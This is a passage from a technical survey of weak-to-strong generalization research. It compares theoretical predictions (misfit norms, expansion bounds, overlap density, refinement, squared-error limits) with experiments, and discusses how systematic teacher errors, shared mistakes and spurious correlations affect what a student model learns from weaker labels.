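The norm also predicts the student's error rather than its gain over the teacher. A teacher with better features usually has a lower norm, and almost any theory predicts that a better teacher will produce a better student. A teacher that can fit everything the student can has a norm near zero and produces an excellent student, but that student may not improve on its teacher. A stronger test would compare teachers of equal accuracy. Computing the norm requires two settings, a cutoff for which coordinates to keep and a regularization strength, and anyone who wants to use the norm without labels has to choose both without labels.

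In related work, *Discrepancies are virtue* (Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the teacher's variance, the part of its error that would change with a new training sample. The analysis uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of feature directions that matter for the task. As Oliveira and Paquette summarize the result, the student inherits the teacher's variance along directions that the two models share and reduces it along the others. Gains should therefore be larger when both models use few directions and those directions differ between them.

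These two theories can rank the same teachers in opposite orders. A teacher whose features cover all of the student's has the best possible norm, but the student also inherits all of its variance because the two share every direction. The theories are compatible, since one concerns what the teacher can't express and the other concerns noise in what it has learned. But a test of Dong and colleagues' prediction has to measure the gain, because a correlation with the student's error alone could have the wrong sign.

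### Expansion on film reviews

The expansion theory of Lang and colleagues applies when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes without also erring on similar examples that the teacher labeled correctly. Within one class, say negative film reviews, let *U* be the correctly labeled reviews that the student gets right while giving the same answer to all their neighbors, such as paraphrases. Expansion with constant *c* means that the share of mislabeled reviews that have a neighbor in *U* is more than *c* times the share of correctly labeled reviews that belong to *U*.

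Suppose *c* is 0.8 and *U* contains 90% of the correctly labeled reviews. Then more than 72% of the mislabeled reviews have a neighbor in *U*. The student gives each of these the same correct answer as its neighbor, so it corrects more than 72% of the teacher's mistakes.

Corrections have a simple relation to the student's error. On a yes-or-no question, the student disagrees with its teacher either by correcting a mistake or by making a new one. Counting all three quantities as shares of the reviews gives

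student's error = teacher's error + disagreement − 2 × corrections

Expansion puts a lower limit on the corrections and therefore an upper limit on the error. If α is the teacher's error and the student treats all neighbors alike, Theorem 4.1 becomes

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3*c*/2)

With *c* = 0, the bound is only the triangle inequality. A larger *c* tightens it, and it can fall below α. Another version of the theorem covers less consistent students. It requires only that the student give most reviews the same answer as most of their neighbors, but it also requires a stricter form of expansion.

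To check the condition, Lang and colleagues used IMDb film reviews and the teacher that looks for "incredible" and "horrible". They created a neighbor for each mislabeled review to link the teacher's mistakes to its correct labels. A paraphrase model first rewrote the review without either word. GPT-4 then paraphrased one sentence of that version to include the word that matched the true label, so that the teacher would label it correctly. To estimate *c*, they trained linear classifiers on frozen SentenceBERT features with many different samples of the data, measured the expansion for each, and kept the smallest value, which was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones.

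The student's errors below are the worst of five training runs. Lang and colleagues calculated the bounds from slightly tighter versions of their theorems.

| Reviews | Teacher's error | Disagreement | Bound on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, labeled by the teacher | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive, labeled by the teacher | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| Negative, unlabeled | | | 37% | 16% |
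| Positive, unlabeled | | | 33% | 29% |

The bound was close on the labeled reviews and distinguished the negative reviews, where the student improved on the teacher, from the positive ones, where it did not. If the figures in each row come from the same run, the student corrected about 9.5 of the teacher's 11 mistakes per hundred negative reviews and added about 2.5 of its own. On positive reviews, it corrected about 13.5 mistakes per hundred and added about 15.5.

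These are explanations after the fact more than forecasts, because the calculation requires correct labels to identify the teacher's mistakes and a trained student to measure disagreement with the teacher. The value of *c* may also be too high, which would make the bound too low, because the search tries only some of the possible classifiers and can miss the worst one.

The test covers one dataset, a very crude teacher and frozen features. Lang and colleagues use a classifier that only counts words to show how much the student's hypothesis class matters. If it puts a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, it copies the teacher exactly and does no better. A fully fine-tuned transformer could surely learn the same rule, so expansion may be poor over all the functions it can represent, though it could still hold for those that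 training reaches. The search by repeated training would also work for full fine-tuning, but it would take much more compute.

Xue and colleagues object that this theory explains the gain entirely by underfitting, while large networks can fit wrong labels in training and still do well on new inputs. But the theorem can also apply to a student that memorizes its training labels and disagrees with the teacher on other inputs, because the theorem's measure of disagreement covers the whole distribution.

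### Examples with both easy and hard patterns

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) make the abstract expansion condition more concrete in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They divide the data by whether each example contains an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both. The teacher can use easy patterns, but only the student can learn hard ones. Examples with both, called overlap examples, let the student learn hard patterns in the same way as in Oh and colleagues' model.

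The prediction is that the gain grows with overlap density, the share of training examples that contain both patterns. Their Theorem 4.1 adapts Lang and colleagues' argument to examples with only the hard pattern. Let ε be the teacher's error on these examples, and let *a* be the share of correctly labeled overlap examples on which the student agrees with the teacher and treats neighbors alike. Then

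student's error on hard examples ≤ disagreement + ε(1 − 2*ca*)

For instance, if ε is 0.4, *c* is 0.8, *a* is 0.95 and the two models disagree on 35% of the hard examples, the student's error there is at most about 0.14. Overlap density enters this formula indirectly, through *c* and through how well the student can learn the hard pattern from the available examples.

Real datasets don't come with labels for easy and hard patterns, so Shin and colleagues estimate them in two steps. First, they classify an example as hard-only if the teacher has low confidence on it. Then they classify a remaining example as overlap if its features have a large inner product with those of some hard-only example.

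In their language-model experiments, Shin and colleagues used a Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion weights as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student on 19 datasets. They varied the share of overlap examples in the student's training set from 0% to 100%. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share and approached its strong ceiling on some datasets. On others, the student stayed near its teacher's accuracy, or did worse when there were too few overlap examples or the detection was too noisy. All the students were linear probes. Shin and colleagues justify this by citing Burns and colleagues' finding that probes and full fine-tuning often show similar trends, but similar trends across model sizes don't guarantee that both respond in the same way to the choice of data.

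Cleaner labels could be a simpler explanation for the rise in accuracy. The first step removes examples on which the teacher is unsure, and those probably have the least accurate labels. A training set with more detected overlap examples is therefore also likely to have cleaner labels, which would help the student even if hard patterns played no part. To separate the two explanations, one could compare overlap examples with examples that lack the hard pattern but on which the teacher is equally confident.

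A synthetic experiment avoids this problem because the patterns are known. Shin and colleagues started with 100 easy-only and 100 hard-only examples and added overlap examples five at a time. Most of the student's improvement over the teacher came on hard-only test examples, as the theory predicts. With few overlap examples, the student was worse than its teacher even on easy ones, because it had trained on nearly random labels for the hard examples.

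They also used the estimate to choose data. An algorithm learned which of two sources to sample from, one with 90% detected overlap and the other with 10%. It produced better students than random sampling on Amazon Polarity and DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues. They don't expect this to work on every dataset, since some contain few overlap examples. The result is useful for collecting data, though cleaner labels could also explain it.

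### Training GPT models on weak answers

Somerstep and colleagues make a less favorable prediction. In their 2024 model, fine-tuning pulls the student toward the teacher's answers and regularization pulls it back toward its original behavior. If η is the strength of the second pull, Proposition 3.2 implies that the student's expected squared error is at least

(teacher's squared bias + η² × original model's squared bias) / (1 + η)²

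plus a term that is never negative. With η = 0 the student inherits the teacher's whole bias. With η = 1 it inherits a quarter of each. This floor doesn't by itself imply that the student gets worse. In the pirate example, the damage comes from the fact that the large model starts with the wrong style but the right facts.

Their relabeling procedure, refinement, is meant to avoid this damage. In the theory, the chance that the large model infers the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of weak examples in its prompt. The examples don't have to be correct, but bad ones are less informative. If the alignment between the teacher's function and the true one is halved, the model needs four times as many examples to reach the same certainty.

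Somerstep and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, using small chat models such as Falcon-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B as teachers. The three tasks were adopting the pirate persona, explaining science through analogies, and solving math problems from the GSM8K and MATH datasets. For the first two, GPT-4o scored content and style separately from 1 to 10, with ten scores averaged per answer.

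Plain fine-tuning on the teachers' pirate answers lowered the students' content scores well below those of the original models, and worse teachers caused larger drops. Refinement kept the scores close to or above the original. In math, plain fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo's original accuracy with any of the three teachers on either dataset, and often reduced it substantially. Training on refined answers improved it. For GPT-4o-mini, refinement worked better than plain fine-tuning but improved little on the original model.

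They also compared refinement with bootstrapping, in which the weak model trains GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then trains GPT-4o-mini. The table shows their published scores, averaged over four teachers.

| Method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |

On the TruthfulQA questions, bootstrapping and refinement transferred the style equally well on average, but bootstrapping reduced accuracy far more. On AlpacaEval, refinement kept the content but lost some of the style. Each test had only 100 questions.

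These results are good evidence that imitating weak answers can damage a capable model. PGR doesn't measure such damage, so the results are compatible with Burns and colleagues' gains. They are weaker evidence for the latent-concept model itself, because the refined answers come from the strong model, and many theories would predict that training on them preserves its accuracy. A useful control would be to ask the model for pirate answers without showing it any weak examples, then train on those answers. Somerstep and colleagues also had no access to the GPT models' weights, so it is unclear how closely the fine-tuning corresponds to training every weight.

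*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that refined answers keep an error whenever the model can mistake one concept for another. If the model puts 80% probability on the pirate persona after reading the examples in a prompt, about a fifth of the refined answers will be in its ordinary style, and collecting more of them doesn't change that share. This is compatible with the earlier theorem, where the error disappears only as the number of examples in each prompt grows.

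They also describe a procedure that would remove the error in theory. It separates the strong model's behavior into concepts, uses the weak answers only to decide which concepts are wanted, and takes the answers from the strong model. In a persona experiment with GPT-4o-mini, they approximated this by clustering the strong model's answers and training on the cluster closest to the weak data. Plain weak training reduced accuracy. Refinement kept accuracy but didn't fully transfer the persona, while the clustering method kept accuracy and transferred the persona. The experiment assumed that the strong model's answers already included the desired persona, which makes clustering much easier than it would be for mathematical reasoning.

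On GSM8K, refinement again helped GPT-3.5-Turbo more than weak training did, but less than training on GPT-4o's answers, which Somerstep and colleagues use as a stand-in for ideal labels. Because GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-3.5-Turbo, part of the difference may come from new knowledge in its answers rather than from a flaw in refinement.

### The square of the teacher's error

Random-feature models predict how the student's error should change as the teacher improves. Measure squared error on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. The limit that Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025, which Oliveira and Paquette also derive from their own formulas, is then

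student's error ≥ (teacher's error)²

The square arises because the teacher in this model is the best fit to the target *G* that its features allow. If its error is ε, its function is (1 − ε)*G* + *R*, where *R* is uncorrelated with *G* and has an average square of ε(1 − ε). The shrinkage of *G* contributes ε² to the teacher's error and *R* contributes the rest. A student that removes *R* completely but keeps the shrinkage therefore has an error of ε². A teacher error of 0.1 gives a student error of 0.01, and the same calculation turns 0.4 into 0.16 in Xue and colleagues' toy example.

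A student can reach this order of improvement on targets with a single level of complexity, but the improvement can be smaller on targets that mix levels. Oliveira and Paquette add a small complex component to a simpler target with *d* input dimensions. With *d*³ units, the teacher can't learn the complex component, and the errors of the teacher and the best student both shrink like 1/*d*, so the gain is at most a constant factor. With *d*⁵ units, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/*d*³ and the best student's like 1/*d*⁵, which is the teacher's error to the power 5/3. The two components have different ideal stopping times.

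The slope on a log-log plot of the two errors should therefore be 2 in the best case and lower for many mixed targets. Oliveira and Paquette's formulas closely match simulations of random-feature networks with up to 28 input dimensions. This supports the mathematics but not its use for language models. Testing that would require training one student on many teachers and fitting the slope.

Such a fit would need a carefully chosen measure of error, because the squared law doesn't carry over to accuracy. In the ideal case, the student's remaining error is pure shrinkage, which brings every score closer to zero but never changes its sign, so a yes-or-no classifier based on those scores would make no mistakes. The teachers' errors would also have to cover a wide range. If the teacher's error falls from 0.4 to 0.2, a squared law predicts that the student's error falls by a factor of four, while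 a proportional law predicts a factor of two, and questions with ambiguous answers could easily make that difference hard to detect.

### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Test | Type of training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues: the student's error follows the norm computed from both models' features | Qwen-7B with 28 teachers, three language datasets | All weights | Strong rank correlation across teachers |
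| Same prediction | NV-Embed-v2 with 22 teachers, two sets of moral judgments | Linear probe | Strong rank correlation across teachers |
| Lang and colleagues: expansion limits the student's error | SentenceBERT with a keyword teacher, IMDb reviews | Linear probe | Bound 1 to 2 points above the actual error on labeled reviews, 4 to 21 on unlabeled ones |
| Shin and colleagues: more overlap examples give larger gains | Llama 3 8B with a Qwen1.5 0.5B teacher, 19 datasets | Linear probe | Accuracy generally rose, possibly because of cleaner labels |
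| Somerstep and colleagues: weak answers damage the student and refinement avoids this | GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, persona, analogies and math | Fine-tuning without access to the weights | Damage in persona and often in math, mostly avoided by refinement |
| Somerstep and colleagues on refinement: some error remains | GPT-4o-mini on personas, GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K | Fine-tuning without access to the weights | Incomplete persona, and math accuracy below training on GPT-4o's answers |
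| Oliveira and Paquette: the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's | Simulated random-feature networks, no language model | Output layer | Formulas matched the simulations |

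## Independent errors against systematic ones

None of the main theorems explicitly assumes that the teacher's errors are random, but the pattern of those errors matters a lot. Training rewards the student for predicting the teacher's labels, and some errors are much easier to predict than others. Two equally accurate teachers can therefore produce very different students.

### The best predictor of imperfect labels

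Suppose that someone takes correct yes-or-no labels and flips each one with probability *r*, whatever the question. Then

P(label is yes) = *r* + (1 − 2*r*) × P(true answer is yes)

If *r* is 0.3, a question has a 70% chance of being labeled yes when the true answer is yes, and a 30% chance when it is no. A student that fits the labels as well as possible learns these probabilities, and rounding them gives the correct answer every time. The same holds for any *r* below one half. The true answers are still the best predictor of the noisy labels, although they match only 70% of them in this example.

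With limited data, the student can still be wrong by chance. Suppose it treats 11 examples alike and each label is independently flipped with probability 30%. The probability that most of the 11 labels are wrong is about 8%. With 101 such examples, it is less than 1 in 10,000.

If the error rate *r*(*x*) depends on the input, the best predictor is still correct wherever *r*(*x*) is below one half, but it copies the teacher's error wherever *r*(*x*) is above one half. A trained teacher normally gives the same answer each time it sees the same question, so for a student that could tell all questions apart, *r*(*x*) is always 0 or 1 and the best predictor is the teacher itself. For a real student, what matters is the teacher's error rate within each group of questions that the student cannot tell apart.

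Suppose the teacher answers 1,000 questions, 250 of which contain a double negative. It gets 200 of those 250 wrong and 100 of the other 750 wrong, for a total of 300 errors. Both students below can learn the correct answers, but only one can also learn to treat double negatives differently.

| Student | Best fit to the labels | Agreement with teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't single out double negatives | Correct answer everywhere | 70% | 100% |
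| Can single out double negatives | Wrong answer to all 250, correct answer to the rest | 85% | 75% |

The same 300 mistakes are effectively random for the first student and partly systematic for the second. Burns and colleagues conjecture that this holds for language models too. They expect that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating the labels will gain less from plain fine-tuning.

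### How much of the disagreement is progress

Under convexity and realizability, the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues guarantees that the student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit, the amount by which the two disagree. This holds even if the teacher's mistakes are systematic. The student can fit such mistakes, which only reduces the misfit and therefore the guaranteed gain.

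Without those two assumptions, some of the student's disagreements with its teacher are new mistakes. For example, if a teacher is wrong on 300 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, its student might copy 200 of these errors, correct 100 and add 30 of its own.

| | Student right | Student wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 670 | 30 | 700 |
| Teacher wrong | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

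Accuracy rises from 70% for the teacher to 77% for the student. The two models disagree on 13% of the questions. The student corrects the teacher on 10% of the questions and makes new mistakes on 3%, for a net gain of 7 points, about half the disagreement. If every disagreement were a correction, the student would be 83% accurate. The extra term in the misfit inequality of Xu and colleagues would have to be at least 6 points here, to cover the difference between the disagreement and the gain.

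Two formulas help in reading published agreement figures. With everything expressed as a share of all questions,

agreement − teacher's accuracy = copied mistakes − new mistakes

student's accuracy − agreement = corrected mistakes − copied mistakes

If agreement exceeds the teacher's accuracy, the student must therefore be copying some of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after plain fine-tuning was consistently high on the language tasks, in chess and in reward modeling, and often noticeably above the teacher's accuracy. By the second formula, a student whose accuracy exceeds its agreement has corrected more than half of the teacher's mistakes. They saw this in a handful of settings when they added the auxiliary confidence loss, which pulls the student toward its own predictions.

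### Experiments that vary the errors

Burns and colleagues tested the role of error structure with artificial teachers. In one experiment, the teachers were linear probes trained on the first *k* features that a mid-sized model computes for the SciQ questions. The probes were trained on 10,000 examples and then gave yes-or-no labels to 13,000 more. A student that uses all the features can reproduce any of these teachers exactly by giving the extra features zero weight.

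| Errors in the labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Those of a probe on fewer features | Little gain, and agreement well above the teacher's accuracy |
| Random flips, at the same error rates | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| Those of a 300-feature probe, plus random flips | Accuracy close to that of the 300-feature probe |

The last row separates the two kinds of error most clearly. The student removed the random flips but kept the probe's own mistakes, as the best predictor of those labels would. In the first row, agreement was still below 100%. Burns and colleagues attribute this to the finite dataset and a light penalty on large weights.

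They then made several sets of labels for each language dataset, all as accurate as a given weak model's labels. They started from the correct labels and flipped the required number in one of five ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts
- on the shortest prompts
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- on the examples where the strong ceiling model was correct and most confident

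PGR varied widely between these sets, so label accuracy doesn't determine how well the student does. The methods for improving on plain fine-tuning also worked differently across sets. But the error patterns differ in more than one way. Prompt length is easy to detect, so a student can quickly learn to reverse its answer on long prompts. Errors made by flipping the strong model's most confident answers also follow a pattern, but the student has to contradict those answers to copy it.

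In a third experiment, Burns and colleagues ended every prompt with a sentence stating whether the weak teacher model judged the answer correct or incorrect and asking for the student's opinion. The labels stayed the same, but the student could now match them by repeating one word.

| Training | Average PGR, original prompts | Average PGR, teacher's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
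| With the auxiliary confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The gain from plain fine-tuning almost vanished. With the confidence loss, students still did noticeably better than their teachers on several tasks, but the average gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

This is strong evidence that the gains depend on the teacher being hard to imitate. The student's pretrained knowledge and the accuracy of its labels were unchanged, so neither is enough for a gain. But the test is an extreme case, because a student that reads the teacher's answer doesn't need to learn where the teacher goes wrong. A student that has to predict the teacher's mistakes from the question alone will usually copy fewer of them.

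### Larger students copy fewer errors

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' wrong answers less often than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to imitate their teachers. This held even without early stopping. The result was the same when they measured cross-entropy loss instead of agreement.

On yes-or-no questions, students' lower agreement with the supervisor's mistakes is partly another way of describing their gains, since a student that disagrees with a wrong answer is right. The finding is still informative because training rewards students for matching the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones. It counts against the idea that students copy whatever they have the capacity to copy, at least with the limited fine-tuning data used here. Burns and colleagues cite similar results from distillation studies in 2018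 and 2021, in which networks often had trouble matching another network's predictions even when they were large enough to do so.

Another experiment added random noise to the weak labels to make imitation harder. Students then matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not become more accurate. Random flips at a rate below one half don't change which answer is the more likely label for each kind of question, so the best predictor still copies the same systematic mistakes.

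### Mistakes that the models already share

The student would have made some of the teacher's mistakes anyway. In those cases, neither the teacher's labels nor the student's own knowledge points to the right answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies how such overlap affects weak-to-strong training.

They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because both models are accurate. Two models with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes already agree on 82% of yes-or-no questions. Their measure, which they call CAPA, is

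similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is that of two independent models with the same accuracies. In the 1,000-question example, teacher and student would agree on 60.8% of the questions by chance. They actually agree on 87%, which gives a similarity of 0.67. CAPA also uses the models' probabilities, so two models that give 0.49 and 0.51 for the same answer count as nearly alike.

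Goel and colleagues paired each of four teachers with 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments. They trained the students using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and added the auxiliary confidence loss. The table shows average accuracies over the 180 combinations.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before weak training, with a new output layer | 75.1% |
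| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student after weak training | 82.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 86.3% |
| Teacher and strong ceiling combined, counting a question if either is right | 89.2% |

The students improved more on tasks where they had been less similar to their teachers before weak training. Improvement is measured from the student's own starting accuracy and was 7.4 points on average. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after accounting for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. The gain over the teacher was 3.3 points, or a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.46.

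The correlation warrants caution for two reasons. Similarity depended mostly on the task and varied little between pairs of models, so the 180 runs provide little more information than 15 tasks would. Goel and colleagues also left out some weaker teachers after their students lost accuracy on some tasks. The result therefore describes teachers that start out ahead of their students.

On test questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time. On questions that both got wrong, it was right only about 10% of the time, and Goel and colleagues found that about 10% of predictions change anyway when a model trains on a different half of the data. By the averages in the table, the teacher was wrong on 20.8% of the questions. The ceiling model was also wrong on about half of those, so the student had little chance of correcting them.

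The student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right and the strong ceiling model got wrong. It had evidently learned some correct answers that the ceiling model had not, so the strong ceiling is not a true upper limit. A student that disagrees with its teacher also sometimes gets a question wrong that the teacher got right.

On training questions where the teacher was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right only 56% of the time. Each question has two possible answers, so the student gave the teacher's wrong answer on 44% of these questions, but on only 28% of the equivalent new ones. This suggests that it learned some of the teacher's mistakes as isolated facts about particular examples, which didn't carry over to new questions. The other mistakes behaved like systematic errors, or were ones that the student tended to make by itself.

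Other evidence suggests that language models often make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models from a public leaderboard, each with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More accurate models were more similar in their mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 2,485 pairs of models on the HELM benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more often if both were accurate overall. On a four-option question, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time.

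Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of combining teachers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Training a student on the majority's labels would remove mistakes that only one teacher makes but keep the common ones.

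These findings are consistent with the result that larger students copy fewer errors. The leaderboard study compares models of similar ability, while the weak-to-strong experiments pair models of very different ability. But as the teacher's ability gets closer to the student's, the student is likely to share more of the teacher's mistakes.

### Spurious correlations

Systematic errors often come from a feature that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. It will then tend to fail on pictures with an unusual background.

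Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, model this case with linear regression on fixed features. Both models can represent the truth, but the teacher mixes the relevant features with the background more than the student does. Let *a* be the minority group's share of the teacher's training data, *b* its share of the student's data and *t* its share of the test data. If the two models represent the background in unrelated ways, the part of each error that comes from the spurious correlation is proportional to

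teacher: (*t* − *a*)²

student: (*b* − *a*)²

with the same constant in both. The formula for the student compares its data with the teacher's data, and the test data drop out. The teacher's estimates are most reliable for the mix of groups that it trained on. A student that can't express the teacher's background features replaces them with their average effect in its own data. If its data contain the same mix, it therefore inherits the teacher's most reliable behavior and applies it to every group.

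Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the teacher's data and half of the test data, so the teacher's term is 0.16. If the minority is also 10% of the student's data, the student's term is zero. Balancing the student's data so that the minority makes up half raises the student's term to 0.16, which eliminates that part of the gain. If the minority instead makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and half of the test data, the teacher's term is 0.01 and the student's is 0.09. The student then does worse overall than its teacher if the groups differ enough, however many weak labels it has.

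Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on four image datasets, using five pretrained vision models in different teacher–student pairs. In one dataset, Waterbirds, 5% of the original training pictures show a bird against the wrong kind of background. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, a larger minority share in the student's data increased the gain. When the teacher had trained on the original biased data, the average gain was positive on all four datasets if the student's data had the same bias, and it shrank as the student's data became more balanced. This result supports the theory and is unexpected, because balancing the data is the usual remedy for a spurious correlation.

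They also tested a repair that retrains the student on only the examples where it was most confident after weak training. The retraining still uses the teacher's labels, but with a loss that penalizes confident disagreement less than cross-entropy does. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the teacher was biased and the student's data was balanced, the selection tended to drop minority examples, which moved the student's data back toward the teacher's mix. Burns and colleagues had tried the same loss on language models, without this selection step, and found no improvement.

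Liu and colleagues used only linear probes on frozen features as students. A fully fine-tuned student could learn the background features that its teacher relies on, and then the averaging that protects the student in the theory would no longer apply.

### Choosing teachers by what the student inherits

If some errors are easier for the student to learn than others, the most accurate teacher may not be the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes this for students whose predictions are linear in their training labels, such as linear probes with squared loss. As in Xue and colleagues' theory, a probe with no penalty on its weights inherits only the part of the teacher's error that its features can express, and this part adds to the error the probe would have with correct labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) derives a similar split for high-dimensional linear regression,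 where the student copies the teacher's error in the directions it learns and strongly dampens it in the others.

In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two worlds, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the teacher's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1, and the student had an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error would then be 3 if it inherited only the small part and 6 if it inherited only the large part. In simulations, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction and 0.34 when they were structured.

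Li and Cai also prove that unlabeled data isn't enough to determine which teacher is better. Their proof compares two worlds with identical inputs, teacher predictions and student predictions. In both, the student can't express a feature *v* that the teachers use. In one world *v* is part of the truth, so dropping it makes the error of the first teacher's student 1 higher than the teacher's. In the other, the teacher has the sign of *v* wrong, and the student's error is 3 lower than the teacher's.

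A modest number of correct labels can settle how to weight the teachers. With *m* teachers and *n* correct labels, the expected excess error from choosing the weights is at most of order (*m* − 1)/*n*, no matter how many features the student has. This makes the approach practical in principle, but all the experiments are synthetic, and the theory covers full fine-tuning only where the network stays close to linear. Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy and value diverge as much for real teachers.

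If a teacher's mistakes follow a pattern, a separate model might also learn to recognize them, so that bad labels can be removed before training. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the teacher's internal activations which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those that appear reliable. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler filter, which kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. It helped when the labels were only about 60% accurate, but not once they reached 70% to 80%. A filter based on the teacher's confidence can't catch mistakes that the teacher makes confidently. A learned filter could, but it needs training examples with known answers.

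### When the teachers are people

When people supervise a more capable model, their mistakes may be easier for it to predict than a small model's would be. Burns and colleagues list this as one of the main differences between their setup and the real problem. Language models learn from so much human writing that a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would think or say. The student models in their experiments had no comparable training in predicting small language models. The finding that larger students copy fewer of their supervisor's errors may therefore not carry over to human labels, and the measured gains may overstate what human supervision would achieve.

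Suppose people mislabel 5% of examples, always for reasons the model can predict. A student that gives the true answer with 95% confidence has an average cross-entropy loss of about 0.20. A student that predicts the labelers perfectly has a loss close to zero. The two students favor the same answer on 95% of the examples, and the other 5% all provide evidence for predicting the labelers. Whether training produces the second student depends on which behavior the pretrained model learns more readily and on how long it trains.

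A majority vote among labelers removes most slips of attention, because they are close to random. But a misconception that most labelers share survives the vote, and it becomes easier to learn because the vote removes the random errors around it. This happened in the SciQ experiment with mixed errors, where the student ended up about as accurate as the underlying probe.

The label-in-prompt experiment is the limiting case, in which the student model can predict its supervisor perfectly. Models supervised by people should fall between that result and the ordinary one, but these experiments do not show where. Burns and colleagues propose having third-grade pupils label data for the strongest models and checking whether the results resemble those from weak model supervisors. This test would be most informative on questions where the pupils make a common mistake and the correct answer is known,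 because researchers could then measure the share of those mistakes that the student model repeats and compare it with the model's behavior before training.

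## Independent, identically distributed data against shifted and self-generated data

The theorems measure gain and misfit on the student's training distribution. Those that allow a finite training set also assume its examples are independent. Real training sets often contain several examples from the same question, and teachers and students are often applied to data unlike what they trained on. Some methods from 2026 train the student on text it generates itself, so the inputs change as it learns.

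### The price of a finite sample

For a student that sees only *n* weakly labeled examples, the second theorem of Charikar and colleagues adds terms of this order to the bound on its error:

(*C*/*n*)<sup>1/4</sup> + (log(1/δ)/*n*)<sup>1/4</sup>

Here *C* measures the complexity of the student's class, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption in its first step.

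1. If the examples are independent draws and all outputs are bounded, the average loss on the sample is close to the average loss on the distribution for every function in the class at once. The difference is of order √(*C*/*n*).
2. The student that fits the sample best therefore has a misfit within that order of the smallest possible one.
3. In a convex class, a function with nearly the smallest misfit must lie close to the best fit. The squared distance between them is also of order √(*C*/*n*).
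4. The triangle inequality then relates the student's error to the best fit's error. It works with square roots of distances, which turns √(*C*/*n*) into a fourth root.

If *C*/*n* is 0.01, the fourth-root term is about 0.32 before constants, and halving it takes 16 times as many labels. The table uses the number of trained weights as a rough stand-in for *C*, with 10,000 weak labels.

| Student | Trained weights | (*C*/*n*)<sup>1/4</sup> |
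|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on BERT | 769 | 0.53 |
| BERT, all weights | 110 million | 10 |
| Language model with 7 billion weights, all trained | 7 billion | 29 |

If labels and predictions lie between 0 and 1, no squared error can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for both fully fine-tuned models. Counting weights is crude, and limiting how far they can move might give a much smaller *C*. But Charikar and colleagues prove the first step only for a fixed representation, so full fine-tuning would need a new version of that step anyway.

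The error term covers the worst function in the class, so a large value doesn't mean that real students generalize badly. Researchers can also measure a trained student's misfit on fresh examples, and the size of the class doesn't affect that measurement. But the measurement isn't enough to apply the theorem, because the proof also requires the student to be close to the best fit in its class, and researchers can't confirm this with a held-out set.

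### Several examples from one question

The yes-or-no items that Burns and colleagues made from a single multiple-choice question are not independent, and neither are pairs of replies to the same prompt in a reward-modeling dataset. A teacher that accepts a wrong answer will often also reject the correct one.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If *n* examples come in groups of *m*, and examples in the same group have correlation ρ, an average over them is about as reliable as one over

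*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With 10,000 comparisons, ten for each prompt and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 1,800.

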